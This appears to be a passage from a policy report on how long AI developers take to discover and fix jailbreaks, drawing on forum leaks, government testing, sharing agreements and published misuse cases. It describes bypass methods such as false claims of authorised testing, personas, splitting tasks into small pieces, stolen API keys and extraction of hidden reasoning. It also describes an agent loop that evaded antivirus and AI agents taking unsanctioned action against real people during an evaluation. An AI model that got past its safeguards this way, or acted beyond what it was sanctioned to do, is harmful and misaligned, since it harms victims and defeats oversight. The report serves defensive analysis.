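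Getting access to criminal forums is harder. Security companies keep accounts on them and sell what they learn, and ZeroFox says it also deals directly with criminal groups through covert channels. On 10 June, the day after Fable 5's release, a user of the dark-web forum ReHub claimed to have bypassed the model's restrictions and shared what he described as the complete jailbreak. ZeroFox included this in a report based on sources it had found by 16 June. A developer relying on such reports could have waited up to about a week to learn of the jailbreak, while one with its own ReHub account could have tested the file the same day. A claim by a well-known jailbreaker is hard to miss by comparison. The security news site GBHackers covered Pliny's claim about Fable 5 by 11 June, and @IT's *Claude Fable 5が早速脱獄される ある研究者が検証結果を公開* (2026) relayed it to Japanese readers on 15 June.

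A product that hides its jailbreak still has to send it to the developer's servers, unless it runs on a model the seller hosts. The developer could buy a subscription to the product, send a request containing an unusual phrase, and search its own records for that phrase. If it finds the request, it also finds the text the product added. The method fails if the traffic goes through an account whose conversations the developer does not store.

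### What publication changes

Publishing a jailbreak alerts the developer, but it also gives the technique to people who could not have found it themselves. The Discord users who asked each other for secrecy evidently expected to lose their jailbreaks if the prompts became public. The results for GPT-3.5 also suggest that obscurity helps a jailbreak last. After the November update, three prompts from the smaller sets, two of them from Discord, still worked more than 80% of the time, while no prompt from the largest sets reached 50%. Three prompts are too few to prove that obscurity protected them.

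The new users can shorten the lag, because each use gives offline monitoring another chance to flag the jailbreak. A careful attacker who uses a private jailbreak once a month gives the developer far fewer chances.

An alert helps only if the developer acts on it. In 2023 the popular jailbreaks worked about as well in June as in March, although thousands of people could read them. Shen and colleagues sent their findings to OpenAI and had received no acknowledgement when they submitted the paper. Publishing a jailbreak also gives attackers a text to modify. When the researchers changed about a tenth of the words in the prompts that OpenAI had largely blocked, the success rate of the best one rose from 48% to 86%.

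Publishing a jailbreak is most useful when a capable attacker would otherwise have kept it private for a long time and the developer can fix the problem within days. It does the most damage when the technique is easy to copy and the fix is slow. A confidential report gives the developer the same information without the extra users. A paid product that hides its jailbreak also adds users, but it reveals much less to the developer than a public post does, and the seller has a financial incentive to keep the technique secret for as long as it works.

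## Warnings from other companies, governments and victims

Another organisation sometimes learns that a jailbreak works before the developer does. The technique may work on several companies' models, and a rival may catch it first. Any harm tends to appear outside the developer's systems, for example on a hacked company's network or among the fake accounts on a social media platform. Government testers may have access to a developer's safeguards that no customer has. Any of these organisations can warn the developer, but most see only part of what happened, and some have reasons to wait.

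### What each of them knows

A rival developer that has caught a jailbreak in its own traffic can include the prompt in its warning. Such a warning is about the most useful a developer can get, because staff can try the technique on their own model the same day. If it arrives before anyone has used the technique on that model, there is no discovery lag. But the rival can't tell whether people are already using the jailbreak on the recipient's model, so the recipient still has to search its past traffic. The rival may also delay the warning while it fixes its own model and its lawyers decide what staff may send.

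Security firms investigate break-ins and watch criminal forums. They may find an attacker's software or only a seller's claim, often without the prompt used in the jailbreak. A firm that makes its name by publishing research may also hold a finding back until its report is ready. Others can't find anyone to report to. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Most of the 264 cannot be leading developers, but a firm investigating a misbehaving chatbot may well contact the business that runs it rather than the company that trained the model. According to Professional Security, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have also warned that companies without the right processes might mishandle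 the reports they receive of bypassed safeguards.

A hacked company knows when the attack took place and has whatever files the intruder left behind, but it seldom has the prompts. It may not know that the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one or whether the attacker needed a jailbreak. Malware that contacts a model while it runs is an exception, because it may contain both the prompt and a customer key that the developer can match to an account. The victim has to notice the break-in, investigate it and decide whether to tell outsiders before any of this evidence reaches the developer. A social media platform's evidence is also limited, because the platform can see that a group of accounts posts similar text but not how the operators produced it.

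Police can seize a suspect's computer and read entire conversations, including the jailbreak. This evidence may be more complete than anything a victim has, but it can reach the developer months after the crime, and investigators may keep it secret to protect the case. A developer that stores conversations for 30 days will probably have deleted its own records of the first use by then.

### Jailbreaks found by the UK AI Security Institute

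The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) can find a jailbreak before attackers do because developers let it test models before release. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and internal policy guidance to test its biosecurity safeguards. Testers could read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations, and OpenAI switched off selected safeguards so they could test the others separately. This access lets the institute report both the prompt that worked and the safeguard it defeated, but the institute cannot see whether customers are already using the same jailbreak on an older model.

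The institute has published more about how long jailbreaks take to find than about how long they take to fix. Davies (2025) said in a December talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that the institute's testers had broken every system they tried. Within six months, the time some models resisted jailbreaking had risen from ten minutes to seven hours, which fits the 40-fold difference in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak, as differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributed the gains to developers' work on safeguards.

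In February 2026 UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that the technique refines an attack using only the system's responses. The technique starts from large batches of prompts that the system refuses, so an attacker who used it on a commercial service would probably leave a conspicuous record of failed attempts.

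In April the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version, so there is no independently confirmed fix time.

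According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours. Some allowed long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them, with no apparent loss of skill. OpenAI says that by launch it had worked to reproduce and mitigate the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. This is OpenAI's account, and no title in the institute's own list of posts, whose newest entries date from 26 October 2026, mentions these jailbreaks.

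The card gives no dates for the institute's reports, so nobody can calculate how long those fixes took. It does give an access date for four private testing organisations, which started on 3 June. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch, and it published the card on 9 July, so no fix took longer than 36 days. The average was probably much shorter, since the testers reported findings throughout that period.

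OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. With the safeguards running, the best one it found let the model complete 10% of the tasks in a hacking test, compared with about 84% without safeguards. Further mitigations reduced the 10% to zero. The institute's testers evidently found stronger jailbreaks in far less time, but they had help that a real attacker would lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and live feedback on how its classifiers labelled each attempt. An outside attacker would probably need longer than a few hours, though nobody has measured how much longer.

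Even a well-connected public body can take days to pass on a warning. During a cyber evaluation that began on 25 July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, though the incident did not involve a jailbreak. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says its security team detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. OpenAI says the institute told it six days later, on 3 August, that two of the incident's 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute presumably needed some of that time to work out what the agents had done and whose models they ran on.

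### Sharing between developers

The main arrangement between developers is an information-sharing agreement among the members of the Frontier Model Forum. They founded the Forum in July 2023 with information-sharing as one of its tasks, and the agreement followed in March 2025, after a year of work on its scope and legal protections. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities as things members may share. The agreement covers only serious risks to national security and public safety, such as chemical weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Sharing is voluntary, and the announcement mentions no deadline.

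In testimony to Congress in June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's director, Meserole (2026), named six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many companies whose models may have the same weaknesses are not members. Of the four developers named in the CERT/CC case of spring 2025, only OpenAI belongs to the Forum. The Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) says the Forum will try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

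The update also says that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, but it doesn't give the number of jailbreaks or how quickly they were shared. A collection compiled every few months is useful for training classifiers, but attackers may already have used some of the techniques for months. To shorten the lag substantially, a company has to share each new jailbreak within days of recognising it.

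### Reporting to governments

The US executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, required federal departments to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. Its role is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The order doesn't mention jailbreaks, and this clearinghouse is separate from the independent one for jailbreak reports that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. However, the order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before other trusted partners receive it, which would let officials look for jailbreaks before release.

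After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic went further than the order by promising to join the clearinghouse, to notify the government "quickly" of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them. Anthropic did not give a deadline for notification or define "significant".

The deadlines in the European Union and California are for reporting incidents. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief of May 2026 distinguishes this reporting, which companies make to an authority after an incident and within a set period, from information sharing, which companies use to pool what they know about risks. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for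 a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Members of the public, including victims who can't reach the developer, can also report incidents to the office.

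Neither the EU code nor California's rules require a developer to report a jailbreak merely because it works. The EU code requires serious harm or a serious breach. Most of California's definition of a reportable incident also depends on harm, and the one part that doesn't concerns a model that deceives its developer, not a user who gets past its safeguards. A severe jailbreak could still require a signatory of the EU code to update its safety report to the AI Office, which it must do if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds.

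| Arrangement | Who tells whom | Jailbreak that nobody has exploited | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Members tell each other | Covered, but voluntary | None announced |
| US clearinghouse | Companies and infrastructure operators work with federal agencies | Not mentioned | None for reports |
| Anthropic's promise | Anthropic tells the US government | Covered if "significant" | "Quickly" |
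| EU code of practice | Signatories tell the AI Office | Not an incident | 2 to 15 days |
| California's act | Developers tell the state | Not an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |

These deadlines cannot make the reporting company discover an incident sooner, because they start only once it knows about the incident. They can help other developers if the report explains the technique and the authority passes the warning on. CNAS proposes a process for this, in which the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, and the National Security Agency would receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce them, try variants on models from across the industry and rate their severity. The United States had no such standing process in June 2026.

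### Whether sharing shortens everyone's lag

The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) argues that universal jailbreaks are coordination problems and not one company's bugs. A simple model shows how much coordination could gain. Suppose a jailbreak works on the models of *k* companies, attackers start using it on all of them on the same day, and each company alone would need *T* days on average to recognise it, with the same chance every day. If the companies find it independently, the first one does so after *T*/*k* days on average. If the others need *s* more days to receive and confirm the warning, then:

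average discovery lag ≤ *T*/*k* + *s*

With six companies, *T* = 60 and *s* = 7, the average lag falls from 60 days to at most 17. If the jailbreak works on only two of the six, their average lag falls to at most 37 days.

Real companies would gain less, because their detectors are not independent. Companies that train classifiers on the same published jailbreaks will tend to miss the same new ones, and exchanging collections of jailbreaks probably makes their classifiers more alike. FAR.AI's tests showed that leading models differ in how well they resist known jailbreaks, so a warning may also concern a technique that doesn't work on the recipient's model. The recipient could find this out quickly by testing it.

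Leaks are a more serious problem, because each additional recipient could leak the prompt before all the affected companies have a fix. A sender can reduce this risk by describing the technique without including the prompt or the harmful output, but the recipient then needs longer to confirm it. In June, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of the Fable 5 jailbreak. A company warned this way may have to find the technique elsewhere before it can recognise it.

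Competition gives companies a reason not to warn each other. A warning reveals to a rival that the sender's own safeguards failed, and it lets the rival benefit from monitoring that the sender paid for. This reason is weaker when companies expect to receive as many warnings as they send, and stronger for a company with much better monitoring than the others, whose warnings would also help most.

Antitrust law restricts some exchanges of information between competitors, so lawyers have to decide what staff may discuss. The Frontier Model Forum says its information-sharing system ensures compliance and protects intellectual property, partly by covering only a narrow range of severe risks. Members should therefore not have to negotiate each exchange separately, but the agreement may not cover a jailbreak used for ordinary fraud. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident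 Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says companies need clearer legal frameworks and protections for sharing information with governments.

A recipient may also act before the developer has assessed the report, as happened in the Fable 5 suspension. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, so they already had an agreed way to share jailbreaks confidentially. It isn't clear from public accounts whether Amazon used it, but the finding reached the White House within days. A company that fears losing its product over a disputed finding has a reason to tell the government less, or later. But officials can't let the developer alone decide whether a warning is serious, because the developer loses money if they act on it. CNAS proposes that the government reproduce a jailbreak and rate its severity before choosing a response. It proposes no time limit for this assessment, and the jailbreak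 would still work during it unless the developer restricted the model.

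## How disclosed misuse cases were found

AI developers publish threat intelligence reports on people they have caught misusing their models. The reports describe who the users were and what they did, and some explain what first drew the developer's attention. They are the best public evidence of how developers discover misuse, although much of the misuse they describe did not depend on a jailbreak.

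Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four sources of leads: the company's detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners, and publicly available material. Investigators then review the activity and, where the evidence allows, work out who is behind it. The company lists banning the accounts as a later step, so a ban can come well after the discovery. The date of a ban therefore shows only that the company knew about the misuse by then.

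### What Anthropic says about its leads

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas ranging from hacking to the copying of Claude by rival laboratories. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the report was published on 10 September and is the company's most detailed account of misuse.

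Anthropic says more about how it found some kinds of misuse than others. It explains how it found each of the nine influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. Its own staff and systems found seven, and the other two began with tips, one from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner and one from OpenAI. Internal investigations uncovered four of the six weapons cases, and Anthropic says only that it detected the other two. It does not say how it found any of the ten surveillance cases or the five main hacking cases, though the hacking cases are among the most likely to have involved a jailbreak.

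"Internal" is also a broad label that could cover a classifier's flag, a cluster of similar conversations, or an investigator following up a newspaper article. Anthropic was more specific in March 2025, when it credited Clio, hierarchical summarization and classifiers. It also gave details of one of the 2026 biological cases, in which a classifier blocked a request and staff investigated further because they were worried about the institution named in it.

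The table lists ten hacking, fraud and influence cases from the September 2026 report and two earlier ones. The codes are Anthropic's, and GTG stands for "generative threat group". Anthropic gives the period in which it disrupted all the 2026 cases, but no separate ban dates.

| Case | Start | Detection | Source of lead | Ban | Published | Jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion (GTG-2002) | Not stated | June 2025 | Not stated | Date not stated | August 2025 | Yes, a false claim of authorised testing |
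| North Korean remote workers | Not stated | Not stated | Public reporting, then partners | Date not stated | August 2025 | No, ordinary misuse |
| Espionage (GTG-1002) | Not stated | Mid-September 2025 | Own detection | Over the next ten days | November 2025 | Yes, personas and divided tasks |
| Espionage (GTG-20006) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | December 2025 to August 2026 | September 2026 | Not stated |
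| Hacktivist (GTG-50029) | Active in spring 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Same period | September 2026 | Not stated; stolen access |
| Dating-app fraud (GTG-15001) | Active in April 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Same period | September 2026 | No, ordinary misuse |
| Radio propaganda (GTG-04001) | Not stated | Not stated | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner | Same period | September 2026 | Mostly ordinary misuse |
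| Fake news sites (GTG-54002) | Sites set up in mid-2025 | Signs on 11 September 2025 | Own investigations | Same period | September 2026 | No, ordinary misuse |
| Malaysian election platform (GTG-84005) | Not stated | Not stated | Own detection | Same period | September 2026 | Some requests reworded after refusals |
| Kenyan political posts (GTG-54004) | Not stated | Not stated | Tip from OpenAI | Same period | September 2026 | No, ordinary misuse |

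Three of the ten cases began with a lead from outside Anthropic, and three began with Anthropic's own work. The other four have no stated source. Only the fake news sites case has even approximate start and end dates.

### The fake news sites

A French advertising agency, LKM Company, used Claude to write and rewrite political stories for about 70 invented news outlets. It registered the outlets' web addresses within ten weeks in mid-2025. Anthropic says it detected signs of coordination on 11 September 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Most of the social media accounts that commented on the stories were created in June and July, roughly 6 to 15 weeks before that date.

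Anthropic doesn't say when the agency first used Claude, so this range is not the time from first use to discovery. The detection date is also unclear, because the articles appeared on 11 September but investigators may have found them later, while reconstructing what the network had done.

If the case falls within the period the report covers, Anthropic closed the account no earlier than 1 December, at least 81 days after the articles appeared and four months after the end of July. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but Anthropic describes the disruption as early because the sites had not yet built a real audience. Audience size is a reasonable measure for a propaganda network, but not for a jailbreak that helped someone write malware, where the damage doesn't depend on attracting readers.

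Two more cases allow similar rough limits. A former editor at the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025. If the editor was using Claude for this work by then, at least nine weeks passed before the ban. A group of Russian freelancers began building software for a swarm of attack drones in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic had banned them by the end of August, so they used Claude for that project for at most about three and a half months. The freelancers had opened their accounts months earlier, and eight of the nine did only ordinary work, so the age of an account is a poor guide to when misuse began.

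### Misuse that needs no jailbreak

Several of the ten cases did not require getting past a safeguard. In one, North Korean workers used Claude to obtain and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), 61% of their activity was front-end development, which means building the parts of a website that visitors see. Such requests contain no harmful content for a classifier to detect. Anthropic discovered the accounts through public reporting on the scheme and found more by exchanging information privately with partners.

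The dating-app fraud was equally hard to detect from a single conversation. A studio in China ran more than 20 apps that it advertised as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas on these apps talked with at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play service. Anthropic says no single exchange showed that users were being deceived or charged money.

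Other users got around refusals. One user in China asked Claude for a weekly report on people the authorities regarded as a threat to stability. Claude refused, but the user tried different prompts and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens to be brought under "control". An Iranian malware developer had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into smaller jobs across later sessions. These methods required little ingenuity, but they count as jailbreaks if they drew out material that the safeguards should have stopped.

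Sometimes the safeguards did not cover the request. Claude refused when two Iranian security units openly asked for profiling or propaganda, but it often helped them build surveillance software. In such cases there is no jailbreak technique for the developer to discover, and the fix is to extend the safeguards to a new kind of request.

Outside tips probably matter most for misuse that involves no jailbreak, because it gives the developer's detectors little to flag. A jailbreak that makes a model write malware leaves harmful text in the records, where a stronger offline classifier may detect it. So even if the share of all misuse cases that began with a tip were known, the share for jailbreaks might be quite different.

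The dates in these reports also refer mostly to people and campaigns rather than jailbreak techniques. Investigators may ban a group for hacking with Claude and learn only later how it got the model to help. They may also find a group using a technique that the company has known about for months.

### GTG-1002

The espionage campaign GTG-1002 illustrates both problems. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity in Claude Code, its coding tool. It later concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

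Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports that the attackers chose the targets and had Claude do most of the rest, from finding weaknesses to extracting data. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, says the operators split the attacks into separate tasks and used personas and carefully written prompts to get past the safeguards.

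After first noticing suspicious activity, Anthropic spent ten days working out how large and serious the operation was, and banned accounts as it identified them. It probably recognized within those ten days, perhaps on the first, that its safeguards had failed. This part of the lag was therefore short, though Anthropic took about another seven weeks to tell the public.

The time before the signal is unknown. MITRE dates the campaign to September 2025, which would mean the attackers had been active for at most about two weeks when Anthropic noticed. But MITRE may have taken the month from Anthropic's own announcement, in which case it is only the date of detection. A state-sponsored group could have tested its prompts on Claude for weeks before attacking anyone, and the first test that produced prohibited output would count as first use.

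The extortion case GTG-2002 also used a partly familiar technique. The criminal kept a file of standing instructions that Claude Code consulted in every session. The file falsely claimed that the user was testing networks under official support contracts. With Claude's help, this person may have attacked at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and demanded sums reaching $500,000 or more. Anthropic says it discovered the case in June 2025. It banned the accounts, began developing a classifier for this type of activity and added another detection method.

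GTG-1002's operators told Claude a similar story about three months later, presenting the work as defensive testing by a legitimate security firm. If all false claims of authorised testing count as one jailbreak, Anthropic had already recognised it in June, so the discovery lag for GTG-1002 is zero and the whole delay is fix time. If dividing an attack among many innocent-looking tasks made it a new technique, the discovery lag ran from an unknown date until September. Better monitoring would have helped in the second case, but in the first Anthropic already knew about the weakness and needed a more reliable way to stop people exploiting it.

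### GTG-20006

Anthropic says much more about what GTG-20006 did than about how it found the group. Anthropic links GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western intelligence agencies have attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development kit for a drone's vision system.

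The group also used AI agents to keep security products from detecting its malware. The agents checked whether any product had begun to detect it and, if so, altered and rebuilt it until none did. Security companies normally slow attackers down by publishing new ways to recognise their tools, and Anthropic warns that repeating this process could in theory remove that advantage.

The loop is evidence that the group used Claude repeatedly and for some time, but its duration would not show how long Anthropic took to notice. If such a loop had run for four months when the group lost access, Anthropic might have noticed it on the first day and spent four months identifying the people behind it, or it might have noticed on the last day. If Claude helped to build the loop, the group must also have used Claude before the loop was running, so its total use would have lasted longer than four months.

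The loop also involved another kind of evasion, keeping the malware hidden from antivirus software on the victims' computers. Anthropic does not explain whether Claude's safeguards ever hindered the group or, if they did, how the group got past them.

Microsoft described part of the same campaign first. The group had broken into companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected travellers to its own servers, a method that Anthropic says Microsoft reported in July 2026. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* also cites an August report in which Microsoft said that AI had carried out a significant part of the group's operations. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) adds that Anthropic relied on Microsoft's investigation to link the Wi-Fi attacks to a branch of Midnight Blizzard.

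Microsoft could have given Anthropic the lead, or Anthropic could have told Microsoft about the AI. They may also have found the group separately and then shared their findings. The order of publication doesn't show which happened, because companies often hold back a report until an investigation is over.

### Cases that began outside the developer

OpenAI began investigating a scam network in Cambodia based on a lead from WhatsApp. A messaging service is well placed to notice scams because it carries the scammers' messages and receives complaints from victims, while an AI developer may see only a request to write or translate a friendly message. Scammers have usually begun contacting people by the time such a lead arrives, so the AI developer's lag includes the time the messaging service took to notice.

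OpenAI's tip to Anthropic concerned repeat offenders on OpenAI's own platform. Anthropic then looked for coordinated political posting in Kenya and found a user who had Claude produce posts in batches of exactly 50, written to look like the spontaneous views of ordinary people. Anthropic evidently knew where to look because of the tip, but its investigators still had to find the account. Unless the offenders moved to Claude only after OpenAI removed them, they were using Claude unnoticed while OpenAI already knew what they were doing.

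A Russian speaker in the Central African Republic was using Claude to supply a radio station with daily propaganda that appeared to come from local journalists. The All Eyes on Wagner project contributed what its researchers had learned by studying the station and tracing its funding to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. The researchers could also confirm who the people in the network were, which Anthropic could not easily have done from conversations with Claude.

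Anthropic has a timing advantage over such outsiders because it may see people planning an influence operation, whereas a social media company normally sees the operation once its posts are circulating. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, and found no sign that the system had moved beyond a pilot. The advantage is greatest when the planning itself looks suspicious. If people use the model to write news scripts or short political posts, the deception may be clear only to someone who sees where the text is published.

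In February 2026 the security company Gambit Security reported that an attacker had used Claude to breach Mexican government agencies, so the public heard of the case from an outside investigator. The first use happened no later than the report, and Anthropic could have known about the breach by then. The company might also have caught the attacker earlier without saying so publicly. An investigation of the hacked networks might date the first use, but only Anthropic can say when its staff understood what had happened.

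### Stolen access

A jailbreak is harder to trace when the attacker uses someone else's account. In the case Microsoft calls Storm-2139, a group used stolen customer credentials to reach Microsoft's hosted AI services, bypassed the safeguards and sold the resulting access.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes two cases in which attackers used stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use the model, for weeks. The French-speaking hacktivist GTG-50029 ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, news organisations and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. A purpose-built program searched for exposed keys and switched between them, so the attacker's requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. The attacker got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. In the other case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used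 one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

These durations also don't show how long Anthropic took to notice the attacks, because it does not say what ended the use of the keys. Anthropic may have noticed the attacks, or an owner may have seen an unexpected bill and cancelled a key.

When someone uses stolen access to jailbreak a model, the developer has to discover both the theft and the jailbreak. Cancelling the stolen key ends the theft but does not fix the jailbreak. Staff who treat the incident as a billing problem may never read the conversations, and staff who do read them may at first suspect the customer, because the records show the customer's name.

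### Attempts to extract Claude's reasoning

Some of the clearest attempts to find a way past Claude's safeguards came from rival AI laboratories. Anthropic normally shows users only a summary of the reasoning Claude produces before it answers, because a competitor could train a model on the full text. According to Anthropic, one laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique for obtaining the full text. Nearly all failed, and the laboratory then ran a much larger campaign using the few that worked.

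These techniques fit the definition of a jailbreak, although what they extracted was commercially valuable rather than directly dangerous. The trial also left thousands of failed attempts followed by a few successes, a pattern that offline monitoring should find. The larger campaign still went ahead, so either Anthropic did not notice the trial in time, or it noticed but could not block the successful techniques quickly enough.

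Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI and DeepSeek of sharing another method for recovering the hidden text. It counted Moonshot's traffic from May to July 2026 and DeepSeek's over 14 days in July. On 10 September it wrote that it was still introducing new defences against such tactics. Anyone using the method in July may therefore have been able to keep using it for six weeks or more, unless Anthropic closed their accounts first.

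Closing accounts gave limited protection against organisations of this size. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, but the traffic soon moved to a second pool. At its peak, the campaign sent almost 3 million exchanges a day. Activity on that scale is easy to notice, so even quick detection in these cases would be little evidence of how quickly developers notice jailbreaks that people use sparingly.

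### What the cases can support

The disclosed cases show that a developer's own monitoring, a tip from another company, and research published by outsiders can each uncover misuse, and that some operations continue for months before a ban. They are not enough to determine how long misuse typically goes unnoticed or what share of it each kind of lead uncovers.

Developers choose which cases to publish, and they prefer eventful ones. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it has found, and says they are not typical. An operation usually needs time to become notable, so published cases last longer than the average detected case. There is little to write about when a classifier stops somebody on the first day. The August 2025 report, for example, only briefly covers a North Korean malware campaign that Anthropic disrupted automatically.

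The published reports omit undetected cases, including those that have escaped notice longest, so they make misuse look shorter-lived than it is. The two distortions work in opposite directions, and nobody outside the companies can tell which is larger. Statistical methods can partly correct for missing cases, but they need start and detection dates, which most of the reports lack.

A developer may leave out the date when misuse began because it doesn't know it, for instance if the attacker used several accounts and investigators found only some of them. It may also prefer not to publish the date because a long lag before detection would look bad. If developers omit start dates more often when the lag was long, the cases with dates will make detection look faster than it usually is.

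Anthropic's largest published collection has the same limits. According to Virtual Uncle, a report of 3 June 2026 analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched their activity to MITRE's catalogue of attack methods. That is about 16 accounts a week, and the total is far larger than the handful of hacking cases that Anthropic has described at length. Anthropic selected these accounts because they offered enough detail to classify, so accounts banned after one or two requests would seldom qualify. Anthropic had also caught everyone included, so the study can show what detected attackers do with Claude but not how many others were active at the time.

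The published cases also come mostly from models with weaker safeguards. Apart from one attempt to copy a model, none of the misuse in the September report involved Fable or Mythos. Their safeguards may be the reason. Staff at the Chinese company Zhipu, for example, gave up on Fable and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. But Fable 5 was available for only about nine weeks of the nine months that the report covers, and anyone with a working jailbreak for it would have had good reason to avoid attention. The lack of cases could mean that nobody misused Fable, or that Anthropic had not yet noticed.

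Anthropic's September report omits the breach of the Mexican agencies, although the breach became public during the period the report covers, involved Anthropic's own model and affected a national government. Anthropic may have thought it unnecessary to repeat a case that was already public. But someone who relied only on the company's reports would have missed one of the cases that an outsider disclosed first, and would have overestimated how often the developer is the first to disclose misuse.

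Martin notes that Anthropic published no figures on the overall scale of the misuse it detects. Outsiders could at least measure the detected cases properly if Anthropic published a monthly count of banned accounts, how many days each had been active and the source of each lead. It could do this without naming users or describing techniques.

Asking for more disclosure could also backfire. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works on security at Google, said the public knew of these cases only because Anthropic had investigated them. He warned that some coverage would present the report only as proof that people had used Claude for harm, and that companies will stop sharing such information unless somebody rewards or requires it. Google also develops AI, so he has an interest in how the press treats such reports. But a company that searches harder for misuse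 will find more of it, and if it publishes everything it finds, it will appear to have a worse record than a competitor that doesn't search.

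## Estimating the lag from logs and case records

A developer that has just learned how a jailbreak works can search its stored conversations for earlier uses. The oldest use it can confirm gives a lag for that jailbreak. Using a handful of these lags to estimate how long jailbreaks usually go unnoticed is harder, because the developer has deleted its older logs and has no record of the jailbreaks it hasn't found. Medical statisticians face similar problems when they study how long a disease takes to appear, and some of their methods work for jailbreaks too.

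### Searching old conversations

A look-back search starts with a description of the jailbreak. Earlier users may have worded it differently from the prompt in the bounty report or flagged conversation, so an analyst works out which features make it succeed and describes only those.

The developer then searches its stored conversations for matches. Searching for exact phrases takes little compute but misses reworded versions. Searching for text with a similar meaning finds more of them, along with more harmless conversations. The most thorough test, like the active monitoring of Piet and colleagues, ignores the wording and checks what a prompt does. It takes more compute than the searches, so a developer would probably run it only on conversations that one of them had already selected.

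Finally, staff sort the matches by date and read from the oldest until they find a successful use. Refused attempts and commissioned tests don't count. Staff have to judge success by the stored answer, because repeating the prompt would test today's safeguards rather than those in force at the time. They can stop at the first success if they only want the date of first use, but they have to check all the matches to find everyone who used the jailbreak.

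The estimated lag depends on a single conversation, the oldest match, so one mistake can change it a lot. Suppose the developer recognises a jailbreak on 1 June and the oldest match dates from 3 May, which gives a lag of 29 days. If that match turns out to be a harmless question and the next one dates from 19 May, the lag is only 13 days. If the search misses a variant of the jailbreak, the estimate may be too short, because the first use may be older than any match.

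False matches also take time to rule out. The invented service with 10 million conversations a day would have 300 million in its logs after 30 days. A search that wrongly matched 0.1% of them would return 300,000 harmless conversations.

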